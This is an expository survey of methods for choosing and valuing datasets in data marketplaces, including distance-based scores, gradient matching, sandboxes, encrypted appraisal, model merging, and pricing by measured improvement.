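Trial runs are only practical for a short list of candidates. A large marketplace offers thousands of datasets, and a buyer with a target task and a limited budget wants the combination that helps most, which may not consist of the datasets that look best one at a time. Zeng and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D},\; |S| \le k} u(S)$$

where 𝒟 is the set of candidates, k is the number of datasets the buyer can afford, and u(S) is the gain on the target task from adding the datasets in S to the buyer's own data. If prices differ, the limit applies to the total price instead. Choosing 5 datasets from 25 already allows 53,130 combinations, so matching methods have to estimate u(S) from cheaper evidence than training on each one.

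The answer also depends on how long the buyer plans to train. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) divides 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 into five equal sources, with noise levels from 0 to 90 percent. Its selection method used almost only the clean source when the training budget was small. With a budget of 225,000 images, counting repeats, it also used the source with 22.5 percent noise. That budget was enough to go through the clean source 25 times, and new but slightly noisy images were presumably more useful than another repeat.

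### Describing the task and the data

Most dataset portals match a buyer's keywords against metadata, such as a dataset's title, description and column names. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* that this often fails because buyers describe what they want to accomplish, while dataset records describe what the data contains.

For example, if the bakery in the office district searches for "bakery sales", it will find the resort bakery's records, which made its forecast worse. A log of how many people enter the nearby office towers each day might improve the forecast a lot, but the search would probably miss it because its description doesn't mention bakeries.

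A useful request would therefore include the test data and score, the model, the training method and the data the buyer already has. The buyer should also explain how the new data would fit in. For example, the café's sales records would add rows to the resort bakery's table, while the log of office workers would add a column to the office bakery's table, matched by date. The seller needs to describe what the data covers, who collected and labelled it, where it came from and what the licence allows. Sellers can record such facts in Croissant, a standard metadata format for machine-learning datasets.

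Search improves when it also uses evidence of what people have done with a dataset. KATS, one of the systems Li and colleagues review, links datasets to the scientific tasks they have been used for and searches those links. *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts* (2026) finds datasets through the passages in research papers that cite them. Experts rated its results 4.09 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 2.46 for Google Dataset Search and 2.66 for DataCite Commons. But nobody tested these opinions by training a model on the datasets. The method also can't find data that no paper has cited, such as a defunct airline's emails.

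*From Intent to Improvement* (2026) tests both the search for datasets and the training that follows. Its system, AgenticDS, searches Hugging Face, a large public library of datasets and models. For the search test, a language model wrote 200 requests, each based on the properties of a known dataset, and checks removed any that gave away the dataset's name. The second test trains models on the datasets AgenticDS finds, with the same training budget and settings each time, so differences in score come from the data. Both tests are necessary because a dataset can match a request exactly and still not improve the buyer's model.

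### Measuring the distance between datasets

If the valuer can examine some of the data, it can compare the data with the task directly. A common measure is the optimal transport distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each dataset as a pile of earth spread over a map, where similar examples lie close together. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

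$$\text{OT} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C(z_i, z'_j)$$

Here π_ij is the share of probability mass that moves from training example i to test example j, and C is the cost of moving mass between them.

Suppose a carmaker wants to detect pedestrians in photographs, half taken by day and half by night, and the distance between a day photograph and a night one is 1. A dataset of day photographs is at a distance of 0.5 from the task, because half of them would have to become night photographs to match it. A dataset of night photographs is also at 0.5. Combining the two in equal parts reduces the distance to 0, while combining two datasets of day photographs leaves it at 0.5. The valuer therefore has to measure the distance for the combined data. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) did this for three data holders and found that the combined distance correlated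 strongly with the model's validation performance by the end of training.

*LAVA* uses this distance in place of a trained model's score. For labelled data, its cost has two parts: the distance between the two inputs, and the distance between the classes their labels refer to. If someone labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, the photograph is close to the test cats but its label is not, so the mistake increases the total distance. The method comes with a guarantee of the form

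$$\text{validation loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + s_{\text{loss}}\, s_{\text{model}}\, W + \text{error}$$

where W is the distance, s_loss limits how fast the loss can change with the model's output, and s_model limits how fast the output can change with the input. The error term is small only if similar inputs nearly always have the same label in both datasets.

The guarantee is hard to apply to a large neural network because nobody knows the network's s_model, and any safe estimate would probably be too large to be useful. The guarantee also sets only an upper limit on validation loss. A dataset at a large distance can still have a low validation loss, so the nearer of two datasets could be the worse purchase.

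*LAVA* can be used without knowing which model the buyer will train, but it requires a way to measure how similar two images are. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a network on 10,000 labelled validation images to turn each image into a list of numbers. The results depend on how well those numbers separate relevant from irrelevant data. When the researchers hid photographs of deer among the trucks, 94 percent of the first 500 images flagged were deer, but when they hid cats among the dogs, only 46 percent were cats. Competing sellers in one field are likely to offer data that is harder to tell apart, like the cats and dogs. *LAVA* leaves adapting the method to natural language for future work.

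Later papers have criticised or extended the approach. *KAIROS* (2025) argues that *LAVA*'s formula for valuing single examples drops a term that does not become negligible, and that its fast approximation of the distance adds a bias that grows with the number of dimensions. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) scores mixtures of real and machine-generated data by combining distance with three other terms, which cover the training loss, the amount of data and how readily the untrained network could fit the data.

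### Predicting accuracy from small samples

Kang, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport*, turn a distance into a forecast of accuracy for buyers who have seen only a small sample from each source. They mix the samples in various proportions, train a model on each mixture and fit a straight line that relates accuracy to distance. They then use the line to predict the accuracy of untested mixtures. A more flexible version lets the line's slope and height vary with the proportions. The simple version needed about 15 training runs to stabilize, and the flexible one about 25.

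To predict accuracy with more data, they fit the line at two sample sizes, N₀ and N₁, and assume that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data:

$$\hat{a}(N) = \frac{\ln(N/N_0)\,\hat{a}(N_1) - \ln(N/N_1)\,\hat{a}(N_0)}{\ln(N_1/N_0)}$$

Kang and colleagues make the smaller size two thirds of the larger. If a mixture's predicted accuracy is 58 percent with 667 examples and 60 percent with 1,000, the formula gives 71.4 percent with 10,000. Because the two sizes are so close, the formula magnifies errors, and if the 58 percent figure were 1 point too low, the forecast would be 5.7 points too high. Fitting each line to many mixtures averages out some of the noise. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict an accuracy above 100 percent.

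In Kang and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 images from each of three partly mislabelled sources, the flexible version predicted accuracy on up to 10,000 images with an average error below 2 points. When they used the method to choose 50,000 training images from three sources, the resulting model beat models based on other selection methods, including leave-one-out and Shapley values, by about 3 percent.

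Accuracy was harder to predict for mixtures unlike those used for fitting. In one test, the method was fitted on mixtures that took at most 55 percent of their data from a chosen source, and had to predict accuracy for mixtures that took more. The flexible version's average error was between 0.4 and 1.3 points on three collections but 7.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The simple version did better on MNIST, with an error of 4.3 points, probably because it had fewer parameters to overfit.

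The method assumes that sellers provide honest random samples, that the buyer has test data for the task, and that the sources can be represented in the same way. Results from only three sources are little evidence of how it would work in a marketplace with hundreds. Each added source gives the flexible version more parameters to fit, and there must be enough mixtures to measure each source's effect.

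### When similar data doesn't help

Distance-based methods assume that data resembling the task will be useful for it. This assumption can be tested in robotics, where researchers often train a robot on earlier demonstrations that resemble the new task in their description, appearance or movements. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how each group of demonstrations would change the trained robot's error on a few examples of the new task. One version differentiates through training, as MAGIC does.

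Across 50 simulated tasks, this method performed about 10 percent better than the best earlier methods. On one task, training on the best tenth of the demonstrations gave a success rate seven times that of training on all of them. The robot almost always failed at that task if it learned only from examples of it. The collection included poor demonstrations as well as expert ones, and a clumsy attempt at the right task can look very similar to a good one, so it is not surprising that similarity was a poor guide.

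### Gradient matching and redundancy

The dot product of a dataset's gradient with the target task's gradient measures the dataset's effect on the model more directly than similarity does. However, this alignment score is computed for each dataset separately, so two copies of a good dataset both rank near the top.

Zeng and colleagues correct for this by estimating the effect of all the chosen datasets together. If g_i is the gradient of dataset i and w_i is the weight it receives, training moves the model along the combined gradient Σw_i g_i. The gain from this move has a linear term, which is the alignment, and a quadratic term that depends on how sharply the target loss curves. They simplify the second term by assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. The problem is then to find the weights that bring the combined gradient as close as possible to the target gradient:

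$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^{\top} K w - \lambda\, \beta^{\top} w \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i |w_i| \le k$$

Here β_i is the alignment of dataset i with the task, K_ij is the dot product of the gradients of datasets i and j, and λ sets the importance of alignment relative to redundancy. When two datasets have similar gradients, K_ij is large, so giving weight to both increases the penalty. A negative weight marks a dataset as harmful. The optimisation problem is a convex quadratic program, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Portfolio selection in finance is a close parallel, with expected return in place of alignment and the correlation between assets in place of redundancy.

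Zeng and colleagues illustrate the method with a target gradient of (1, 1), two identical datasets with gradients of (1, 0.1) and a third with (0, 1). The alignment scores are 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so a buyer who could afford two datasets and went by alignment would buy the same data twice. With λ set to 1, the full formula gives these estimates:

| Weights | Combined gradient | Alignment | Penalty | Estimated gain |
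|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.505 | 0.595 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (2, 0.2) | 2.2 | 2.02 | 0.18 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (1, 1.1) | 2.1 | 1.105 | 0.995 |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best weights are 1, 0 and 0.9, which reproduce the target gradient exactly. The buyer then takes the datasets with the highest positive weights, here one of the copies and the third dataset. The table overstates the harm from buying both copies, because the formula assumes that every added dataset lengthens the training step. A developer who keeps the length of training fixed would mostly waste the money spent on the extra copy.

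The paper suggests that the cap on total weight favours solutions that leave out the duplicate. But weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 fit equally well and have the same total, so the formula doesn't determine how to divide the weight between the copies. This doesn't affect a buyer choosing two datasets, because the top two still include the third dataset and one copy. If two sellers each supplied a copy and were paid according to its weight, however, the division could greatly change how much each received.

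### Gains in accuracy and savings in computation

The main experiments measure how far data in other languages helps a model in one language. For Danish and Marathi, the candidates were 25 datasets in other languages, and the test was a translated exam of general knowledge. For Thai, the candidates were mathematics problems in five other languages, and the model learned by reinforcement learning. Some versions replace the gradient with a task vector, which is the change in the model's parameters after a short fine-tuning run on a dataset. The table gives the average accuracy over five random seeds, in percent:

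| How the datasets were chosen | Danish | Marathi | Thai mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.11 | 34.46 | 37.59 |
| Gradient alignment | 46.10 | 34.48 | 37.80 |
| Gradients with redundancy penalty | 46.18 | 34.60 | 42.06 |
| Task-vector alignment | 46.26 | 34.37 | 38.62 |
| Task vectors with redundancy penalty | 46.38 | 34.76 | 40.27 |
| Regression on many retrained models | 45.99 | 34.43 | – |

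The penalty helped in all six comparisons, but the gains in Danish and Marathi were tiny. The best method beat random choice by 0.27 points in Danish, or about 36 of 13,206 questions. The gain in Thai was 4.5 points, but that is only about 11 more correct answers on a 250-question test. Each figure comes from whichever of five selection sizes scored best on the test, and a buyer could not know that size in advance.

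The savings in computation are much clearer. The regression method in the last row fine-tunes a model on many random combinations of datasets, with ten runs per candidate, or 250 runs for 25 candidates. The gradient methods with the penalty took less than a hundredth of the time. The regression method did no better than random choice here, perhaps because the differences between languages were too small to detect with 250 noisy runs.

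Calculating the gradients takes most of the remaining time. For 1,000 candidates it took 89 minutes, while solving the quadratic program took less than 3. Zeng and colleagues estimate that solving the quadratic program for 100,000 candidates would take about 16 hours on a small server. At the speed they measured, calculating the gradients for that many would take about six days.

A buyer can also calculate the weights on a small model and use them for a larger one. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to value seven datasets for an instruction-following task, then fine-tuned four models on the selected data. Compared with task-vector alignment alone, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.4 points on the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.4 on one with 8 billion, 2.0 on one with 12 billion and 1.1 on one with 70 billion. These figures don't measure how much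 the purchased data improved the models. Zeng and colleagues report repeated runs only for the language experiments, so the smaller gains could be noise.

The weights are more useful for choosing datasets than for deciding how much of each to use. When Zeng and colleagues gave higher-scoring datasets a larger share of the training in Danish, every method was less accurate than with equal shares. In their tests, a more realistic estimate of the loss's curvature worked slightly worse than assuming equal curvature in all directions.

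### A direct check on 56 combinations

The accuracy tests show how good the chosen datasets were, but not how well the formula ranks combinations in general. To find out, Zeng and colleagues took eight candidate languages for the Danish task and fine-tuned a model on every possible set of three, 56 in all. They measured how far each set lowered the loss on Danish validation data and compared the results with the formula's estimates:

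| Method | Rank correlation with actual gain | Found among the true top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | −0.175 | 0 |
| Gradients with redundancy penalty | −0.127 | 2 |
| Task-vector alignment | 0.181 | 2 |
| Task vectors with redundancy penalty | 0.396 | 4 |

The last column shows how many of a method's ten highest-ranked sets were among the ten best. Ten sets picked at random would include 1.8 of the ten best on average, and four or more about one time in 15.

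Only the correlation of 0.396 was statistically significant, and the significance test probably overstates the evidence because it treats the 56 sets as independent, although each language appears in 21 of them. If the correlation is accurate, the method puts the better of two sets first in roughly 64 percent of pairs. That is better than guessing but well below the 80 percent that small training runs achieved in *DataDecide*, though the two tests used very different data. A buyer could reasonably use the method to shorten a long list of candidates and then run trials on those that remain.

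The gradient scores did no better than chance, with or without the penalty. Task vectors may have done better because they cover many steps of training, while a single gradient describes only the first. Task vectors also take more computation, because the valuer has to fine-tune the model briefly on every candidate dataset.

### How much data the method needs to see

Before a purchase, the valuer can calculate gradients only from a preview. Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes. If each preview has m examples and there are N candidates, then with high probability the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones is at most on the order of

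$$\frac{kN}{\mu\sqrt{m}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. To halve this limit, a seller would have to show four times as many examples. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the limit, so each preview would again have to be four times as large to make up for it.

The number μ measures how distinct the datasets' gradients are. For two gradients of length 1, it is 1 minus their dot product when that product is positive. Moderately similar datasets with a dot product of 0.5 have a μ of 0.5, while near-copies with a dot product of 0.99 have a μ of 0.01. The near-copies would need previews 2,500 times as large for the same guarantee. The theorem doesn't apply when μ is zero, as in the example with two identical datasets. Near-copies need larger previews because a preview can show how much weight the pair should get in total without showing how to divide it between them. A buyer who needs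 only one of the two can ignore most of this error.

The formula leaves out constants, so a seller can't use it to decide whether to show 50 examples or 5,000. The experiments don't help much either. In Danish, the penalty's advantage over plain alignment disappeared when the valuer used 64 examples per dataset, although the theorem implies that larger previews give better estimates. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the many examples from other languages, which they say obscure the signal from the target task. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their formula, which averages the gradients in a preview instead of adding them up.

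### Recommending datasets by expected gain

Some systems recommend data by measuring or estimating how much it improves performance on a task. The simplest is a public ranking, such as *OpenDataArena*'s leaderboard of post-training datasets, which is based on its standard fine-tuning runs. A buyer whose task resembles one of its tests could start there. The leaderboard scores each dataset alone, so the buyer would still have to check for overlap, perhaps by using the project's records of where each dataset came from.

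Li and colleagues describe several systems that start from the buyer's table and prediction task and look for other tables that would improve the predictions. METAM groups similar candidates and tests only the promising ones on the task, using each result to decide what to test next. Saibot and Mileena save work by storing summary statistics for every table in advance. This suits simple models such as linear regression, which a valuer can fit from sums and products of the columns without seeing the individual rows. Toast, which handles data about places and times, weighs the expected gain from each candidate against the cost of using it.

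*Hierarchical Dataset Selection for High-Quality Data Sharing* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents DaSH, a method for image models that learns from trials which sources are worth exploring. It estimates the expected gain from every source and every dataset, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. To choose the next trial, it draws a random value from each source's range of likely gains, picks the source with the highest draw, and then picks a dataset from that source in the same way. Candidates with uncertain estimates sometimes get high draws, so DaSH keeps exploring them.

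Each trial also changes the estimate for the dataset's source. Suppose the system expects no gain from a hospital's datasets, with a variance of 4 between sources, 1 between datasets from one source and 3 between repeated trials of the same dataset. If the first dataset it tries raises accuracy by 3 points, the expected gain from the hospital's other datasets rises from 0 to 1.5 points. The system can then concentrate on that hospital without testing everything it offers.

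On a benchmark of digit images from five collections, models averaged 51.2 percent accuracy with their own data alone and about 78.3 percent with the data that DaSH selected. DaSH beat the strongest of four rival methods by 17.5 points and the weakest by 26.2, which is the figure Zhou and colleagues highlight. The rival methods are mostly designed to choose examples that represent the whole pool, which works poorly when much of the pool is irrelevant. The benchmark was also easier than a real market. Zhou and colleagues had split each collection into three parts, and training on images from other collections lowered accuracy, so the system mainly had to find the missing parts of a model's own collection.

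DaSH cannot represent redundancy between datasets. It assigns each dataset one expected gain regardless of what else the buyer selects, so two copies of a good dataset would both receive high scores.

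## Letting buyers test data before they pay

Every method for matching datasets to a task needs some access to the data, and sellers have good reason to refuse it. As the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, buyers can't tell what information is worth to them until they have seen it, and by then they have little reason to pay. Sellers can show a few records without giving away much of a large dataset. But measuring a dataset's marginal contribution means training a model on it, and the buyer could then return the data and keep the model.

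According to Chen, Acun and colleagues (2023), in *Data Acquisition*, buyers, too, are often unwilling to share information with sellers, such as their models or what the data is for.

### Descriptions and previews

Chen and colleagues list what 14 marketplaces and data companies let buyers see before a purchase. Six provide only a description and other metadata, six show a few sample records, and one shows sample outputs. They give no information for the last one. In *Try Before You Buy*, Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020) surveyed more than 75 marketplaces and found that nearly all offered a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. Both surveys are several years old.

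Chen and colleagues built a benchmark with five simulated markets to test how well a buyer can choose with so little information. The rules are in the journal version of the paper (Chen, Acun and colleagues, 2025). In each market, 20 sellers offer text passages that people have labelled as positive or negative, with each passage already converted into 768 numbers. The buyer sees five records from each seller, along with each number's distribution and correlation with the label. Each dataset costs $100, and the buyer has $150 and can buy part of a dataset. The score is almost entirely the accuracy of a simple classifier on the buyer's own test data, with a small bonus for unspent money.

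| How the buyer spends the money | Average score in the five markets |
|---|---|
| One seller, picked at random | 71.2 |
| Equal amounts with all 20 sellers | 74.0 |
| Equal amounts, leaving out the four sellers whose statistics match the buyer's data worst | 75.0 |
| The two sellers whose statistics match best | 75.6 |
| The best single seller, known only afterwards | 77.9 |

The statistics helped expose bad sellers but were poor at separating good ones. In every market, buying only from the best seller beat all the strategies that used the statistics, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. The bonus for unspent budget accounts for about 0.7 points of that, because buying one dataset leaves a third of the budget. But in the first market, one way of measuring the match led the buyer to a seller that scored 47, while spreading the money evenly scored 74. Several sellers have identical scores in two or three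 of the markets, so the markets probably share some datasets and are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

### Sandboxes and sequential buying

Other arrangements let the buyer measure more than a preview allows. They differ in what each party learns before any money changes hands:

| Arrangement | Buyer learns | Seller learns | Third party learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marketplace trains the models | Test scores | Nothing | The data, the buyer's code and its test set |
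| Both sides compute on encrypted data | One score, or a yes or no | The same | No third party |
| Sellers train models and merge them | The merged models and their scores | The base model | No third party |
| A broker compares statistics, without a task | Two scores | The main directions in which the buyer's data varies | How much each side's data varies in those directions |

In the first arrangement, sellers upload their data to a sandbox and the buyer uploads its training code and test set. The marketplace trains a model on each candidate dataset and returns only the scores. It has to withhold the models because a buyer that received them could use them without paying for the data. Azcoitia and Laoutaris name four marketplaces that already had sandboxes in 2020, including Battlefin, which deals in investment data. Both sides have to trust the marketplace because it can see the sellers'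 data and the buyer's code and test set.

Azcoitia and Laoutaris also propose a procedure for choosing among several datasets. The buyer purchases one at a time, starting with the dataset whose value most exceeds its price, and stops when no remaining dataset seems worth its price. In the assisted version, the marketplace retests each remaining dataset after every purchase, combining it with the data the buyer already has. With 16 sellers this takes at most 136 training runs, while testing every combination would take 65,536. In the stand-alone version, the buyer gets only 16 scores, one for each dataset by itself, and estimates the overlap by assuming that the next dataset will lose about the same share of its value to it as the last one did.

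That guess can be badly wrong. If datasets A, B and C all had the same low price, the buyer would start with A. Since the buyer had no other data for A to overlap with, they would expect B to add a good deal and would buy it, even though B is a copy of A. B would add nothing, so the buyer would expect nothing from C and stop with A and B, the worst of the three possible pairs. The assisted version avoids this mistake.

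Azcoitia and Laoutaris tested both versions on 11.1 million taxi rides in Chicago. The sellers were the 15 largest taxi companies and a sixteenth combining all the others, and the buyer wanted to forecast hourly demand in one district. When prices were unrelated to value, both versions earned the buyer more than 90 percent of the highest possible profit. Choosing by size worked less well because the big companies mostly operate in other parts of the city. The test values every point of accuracy equally and leaves out the cost of the training runs, which would matter much more for a language model than for a taxi forecast. In simulations where datasets were worth more together than apart, even the assisted version fell short of the highest possible profit.

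### Computing on encrypted data

Secure multiparty computation removes the need for a trusted marketplace. It lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to each other. In one common form, each side splits each of its numbers into two random-looking parts and gives one part to the other side. Suppose the buyer holds 7 and the seller holds 5. The buyer splits 7 into 100 and −93 and gives the seller −93. The seller splits 5 into 40 and −35 and gives the buyer 40. The buyer adds 100 and 40 to get 140, and the seller adds −93 and −35 to get −128. These totals sum to 12, the answer. Multiplication needs extra messages between the two sides, so training a model this way is slow.

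*Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) uses an influence function to score the seller's data without training on it. The buyer multiplies its test gradient by the inverse Hessian on its own computer, since neither depends on the seller's data. The two sides then jointly calculate the gradient of the seller's data and its dot product with the buyer's result. Both learn the final score. If the score would reveal too much, the buyer can set a threshold in advance, and they learn only whether the score is above it.

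The encrypted part takes about as long as a single encrypted training pass over the seller's data. On ten sets of handwritten digits with different shares of wrong labels, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of correct labels. Encrypted fine-tuning took four times as long and ranked the sets perfectly at only one of three learning rates. At the other two, the correlation was below 0.6. A buyer would have trouble noticing a poor learning rate, because it can't watch the training loss.

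The scores were also accurate on breast-cancer records, with an average correlation of 0.88. In another test, the buyer had ten photographs of planes for every photograph of a car and wanted to recognise both equally well. The correlation was 0.92 across all the candidate datasets but only 0.25 among those with more cars than planes, which were presumably the ones the buyer most needed to tell apart. All the models were logistic regressions, so the results don't show whether the scores would be accurate for large neural networks.

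The calculation stays private, but its result can leak information. In the example with 7 and 5, each side can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. A score computed from thousands of records reveals far less, though Xu and colleagues warn that a determined buyer might reconstruct the data from many scores. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, explain why the standard remedy, differential privacy, is poorly suited to valuing single records. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to make the output nearly the same with or without any one record, but valuing a record means measuring the difference it makes. The conflict should be milder for one score covering a whole dataset.

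Xu and colleagues also assume that both sides follow the protocol. A dishonest seller could use good data for the test and then deliver different data. The buyer could catch this by recalculating the score on the delivered data, but only after the sale.

### Valuing data from merged models

Alipour and Amiri (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, propose a method called DMVM, in which the data never leaves the sellers. The buyer gives every seller the same base model, with parameters θ₀, and each seller fine-tunes it on its own data. To estimate what a group of sellers S would be worth together, the method adds up the changes each of them made:

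$$\theta_S = \theta_0 + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Here θᵢ is seller i's fine-tuned model and α scales the changes. The buyer uses the merged model as a substitute for one trained on all the group's data. The buyer tests the merged model on its own tasks, repeats this for other groups, and calculates Shapley values from the scores.

A single seller's model would reveal much of what can be learned from its data, so the sellers hide their models from the buyer. Each seller subtracts random numbers, called a mask, from its model's parameters before sending them. The sellers share their masks with one another and tell the buyer only the sum of the masks, which is enough to recover the merged model. The buyer could still isolate seller 3's model by comparing the merged model for sellers 1, 2 and 3 with the one for sellers 1 and 2, so the sellers shuffle the order of the neurons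 differently for each group. Shuffling leaves the merged model's answers unchanged but prevents the buyer from isolating a seller's model by subtraction.

These protections look weak. The buyer knows the base model, and fine-tuning usually changes it only slightly, so the buyer could probably undo the shuffle by matching each neuron to its original. A seller working with the buyer could pass on everyone's masks. The experiments measure how accurate the values are but do not test these attacks.

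The accuracy is good for a method that works without access to the data. With ten sellers of image datasets and four target tasks, the average rank correlation with exact Shapley values was 0.88. With nine sellers of text datasets and three tasks, it was 0.86. A shortcut that requires access to all the data reached 0.93 for images and 0.82 for text. The typical error in a seller's value was about 3 percentage points for images and 4 for text, which is too large for dividing money among sellers who each add only a few points.

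DMVM also saves a lot of computation when there are few sellers:

| Sellers | Exact Shapley values | DMVM | DMVM with sellers' fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 5 | 35.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 8.2 hours |

Alipour and Amiri leave out the time for the sellers' fine-tuning, so the last column includes it, using their figure of one hour per training run. The number of groups doubles with each new seller, so with 30 sellers the full method would take more than 10 million hours even if each test took only a minute. At that rate, testing 30 random groups per seller would take about 15 hours.

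To keep individual models private, the sellers never produce a merged model for a group of one. The calculation therefore leaves out what each dataset adds on its own or to one other dataset. With nine sellers, this drops two ninths of the weight in the Shapley value. With three, only a third of the leave-one-out value remains, so C would get the whole payment for A, B and C.

The inspection problem also takes a new form, because by the end of the valuation the buyer has working models that contain much of what a model could learn from the sellers' data, and it hasn't paid anyone. The more closely a merged model matches one trained on the data, the more accurate the values are, and the less the buyer needs the data. A contract could forbid the buyer from using the models. Alternatively, a third party could run the tests and return only the scores, but DMVM is meant to work without a trusted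 third party.

### Flattering previews and leaked test sets

A seller who chooses its own preview will show its best records. Suppose only 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 records are useful to the buyer. A random preview of five records would contain only useful ones about once in 100,000 draws, but a seller can pick five useful records every time. Larger previews reduce random error, as in the bound Zeng and colleagues proved, but they don't correct for a biased choice.

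The buyer or the marketplace should therefore draw the sample. This is easy in a sandbox, because the marketplace already has the full dataset. Without a sandbox, the seller could send a cryptographic fingerprint of every record, and the buyer could then name the records it wants to see. The seller could not swap in better records, because their fingerprints would not match the ones already sent.

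Test sets create a similar temptation. A seller who knows the buyer's test questions can raise its score by adding them to its dataset, with answers. Encrypted computation and DMVM both prevent this by keeping the questions secret. But a seller who sees its scores can still resubmit slightly different versions and keep the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 equally good versions will score about 2.5 points too high on average. The logistics company that pays up to $1,000 per point would then overpay by up to about $2,500. The marketplace could limit the number of attempts, as Azcoitia and Laoutaris suggest for buyers who run too many trials, or base the payment on a fresh training run and a second test set.

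Experiments with these methods have mostly tested bad data rather than deliberate deception, which is harder to handle. Alipour and Amiri gave one seller a growing share of wrong labels, and the seller's value under DMVM fell steadily until it became negative. That seller wasn't trying to beat the test, so the result is weak evidence of how DMVM would handle a seller who was.

### Valuation without a task

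Buyers and sellers can avoid manipulation of a shared test set by not using one. Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar (2023), in *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation*, add that the parties may also fail to agree on a test set, or may choose one that represents the task poorly. Their method compares the seller's data with the buyer's without training a model.

The buyer finds the principal components of its data, which are the directions in which the data varies most, and sends them to the seller. The seller calculates how much its own data varies in each direction. Both sides send their variances to a broker, who computes two scores:

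$$\text{diversity} = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{|\lambda_i-\hat\lambda_i|}{\max(\lambda_i,\hat\lambda_i)}\right)^{1/d} \qquad \text{relevance} = \prod_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\min(\lambda_i,\hat\lambda_i)}{\max(\lambda_i,\hat\lambda_i)}\right)^{1/d}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance of the buyer's data in direction i, λ̂ᵢ is the variance of the seller's, and d is the number of directions. In one example with two directions, the buyer's variances are 1.01 and 0.23 and the seller's are 0.53 and 0.47, which gives a diversity of about 0.49 and a relevance of about 0.51. The two scores cannot add up to more than 1, and Amiri and colleagues suggest aiming for about 0.5 for each, so that the new data resembles the buyer's without repeating it.

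The scores were sensible in tests. For a buyer with images of the digits 0 to 4, relevance was highest for a seller with the same digits and fell as the overlap shrank. A seller of random noise had the highest diversity and the lowest relevance. Oddly, though, the formula gives a diversity of zero if the two datasets vary equally in even one direction, however much they differ in the others.

Amiri and colleagues argue that sellers can't fake a particular result because they never see the buyer's variances. They didn't test this, and it seems optimistic. The seller only reports a list of numbers, so a seller who knows the field could guess roughly what the buyer's data looks like and report variances to fit that guess.

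A larger drawback is that the scores don't depend on what the buyer wants to do. The office bakery would get the same diversity and relevance scores for the resort bakery's records whether it wanted to forecast its own sales or those of its planned seafront branch. In the image tests, the scores also don't use labels, so a seller who had labelled every digit wrongly would score as well as one who had labelled them all correctly. Because Amiri and colleagues trained no models, they could not show that either score predicts a gain in accuracy.

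*DAVED* (2024) chooses data for the specific cases a buyer wants to predict, but needs no validation data. Measures that ignore the task are better suited to a first pass through a large catalogue. A buyer can use them to rule out irrelevant sellers before paying for trials on the rest.

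## From estimated value to price and payment

The estimated gain from a dataset sets a ceiling on its price, but competition between sellers and sales to other buyers can leave the actual price far below it.

Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000 to the company considering datasets A, B and C. Together they would raise its accuracy from 50 to 62 percent, so it should pay at most $120,000 for all three. If it paid that much and the sellers divided the money by Shapley value, A and B would earn $45,000 each and C would earn $30,000. The company would gain nothing at that price.

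### Prices below the ceiling

B is a copy of A, so the company needs only one of them. Making another copy costs nothing, so if the two owners compete for the sale, each can keep undercutting the other until the price is close to zero. Once the company has A, it would pay at most $20,000 for the 2 points that C adds. Data worth $120,000 to the company would then sell for about $20,000 or less.

The price a buyer pays also depends on other buyers, because a seller can sell the same data many times. Suppose one firm owns all three datasets, and three companies would each gain 12 points of accuracy from them. The first values a point at $10,000, the second at $6,000 and the third at $1,000. If the firm has to charge everyone the same, it can make one sale at $120,000, two at $72,000 or three at $12,000. Two sales bring in the most, $144,000, so the firm would charge $72,000, which is all the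 data is worth to the second company. The first company would keep $48,000 of the value.

A buyer that pays in advance also risks overpaying if the forecast is too high. It can avoid this by paying only after someone has measured the improvement.

### Charging for measured improvement

Agarwal and colleagues designed their marketplace to work this way. Buyers arrive one at a time, and the marketplace takes each of them through six steps:

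1. It sets a price per point of accuracy before it sees the buyer's bid.
2. The buyer submits a prediction task and bids an amount per point of improvement.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the marketplace uses all the sellers' data in full. If the bid is lower, it degrades the data by adding noise or deleting entries, and it does more damage the lower the bid.
4. It trains a model on the data and gives the buyer the predictions.
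5. It charges the buyer for the measured improvement and divides the money among the sellers.
6. It updates the price for the next buyer.

An ordinary auction would not work well for data. It makes bidders compete for something only one of them can have, such as an advertising slot, but a marketplace can give the same data to every bidder.

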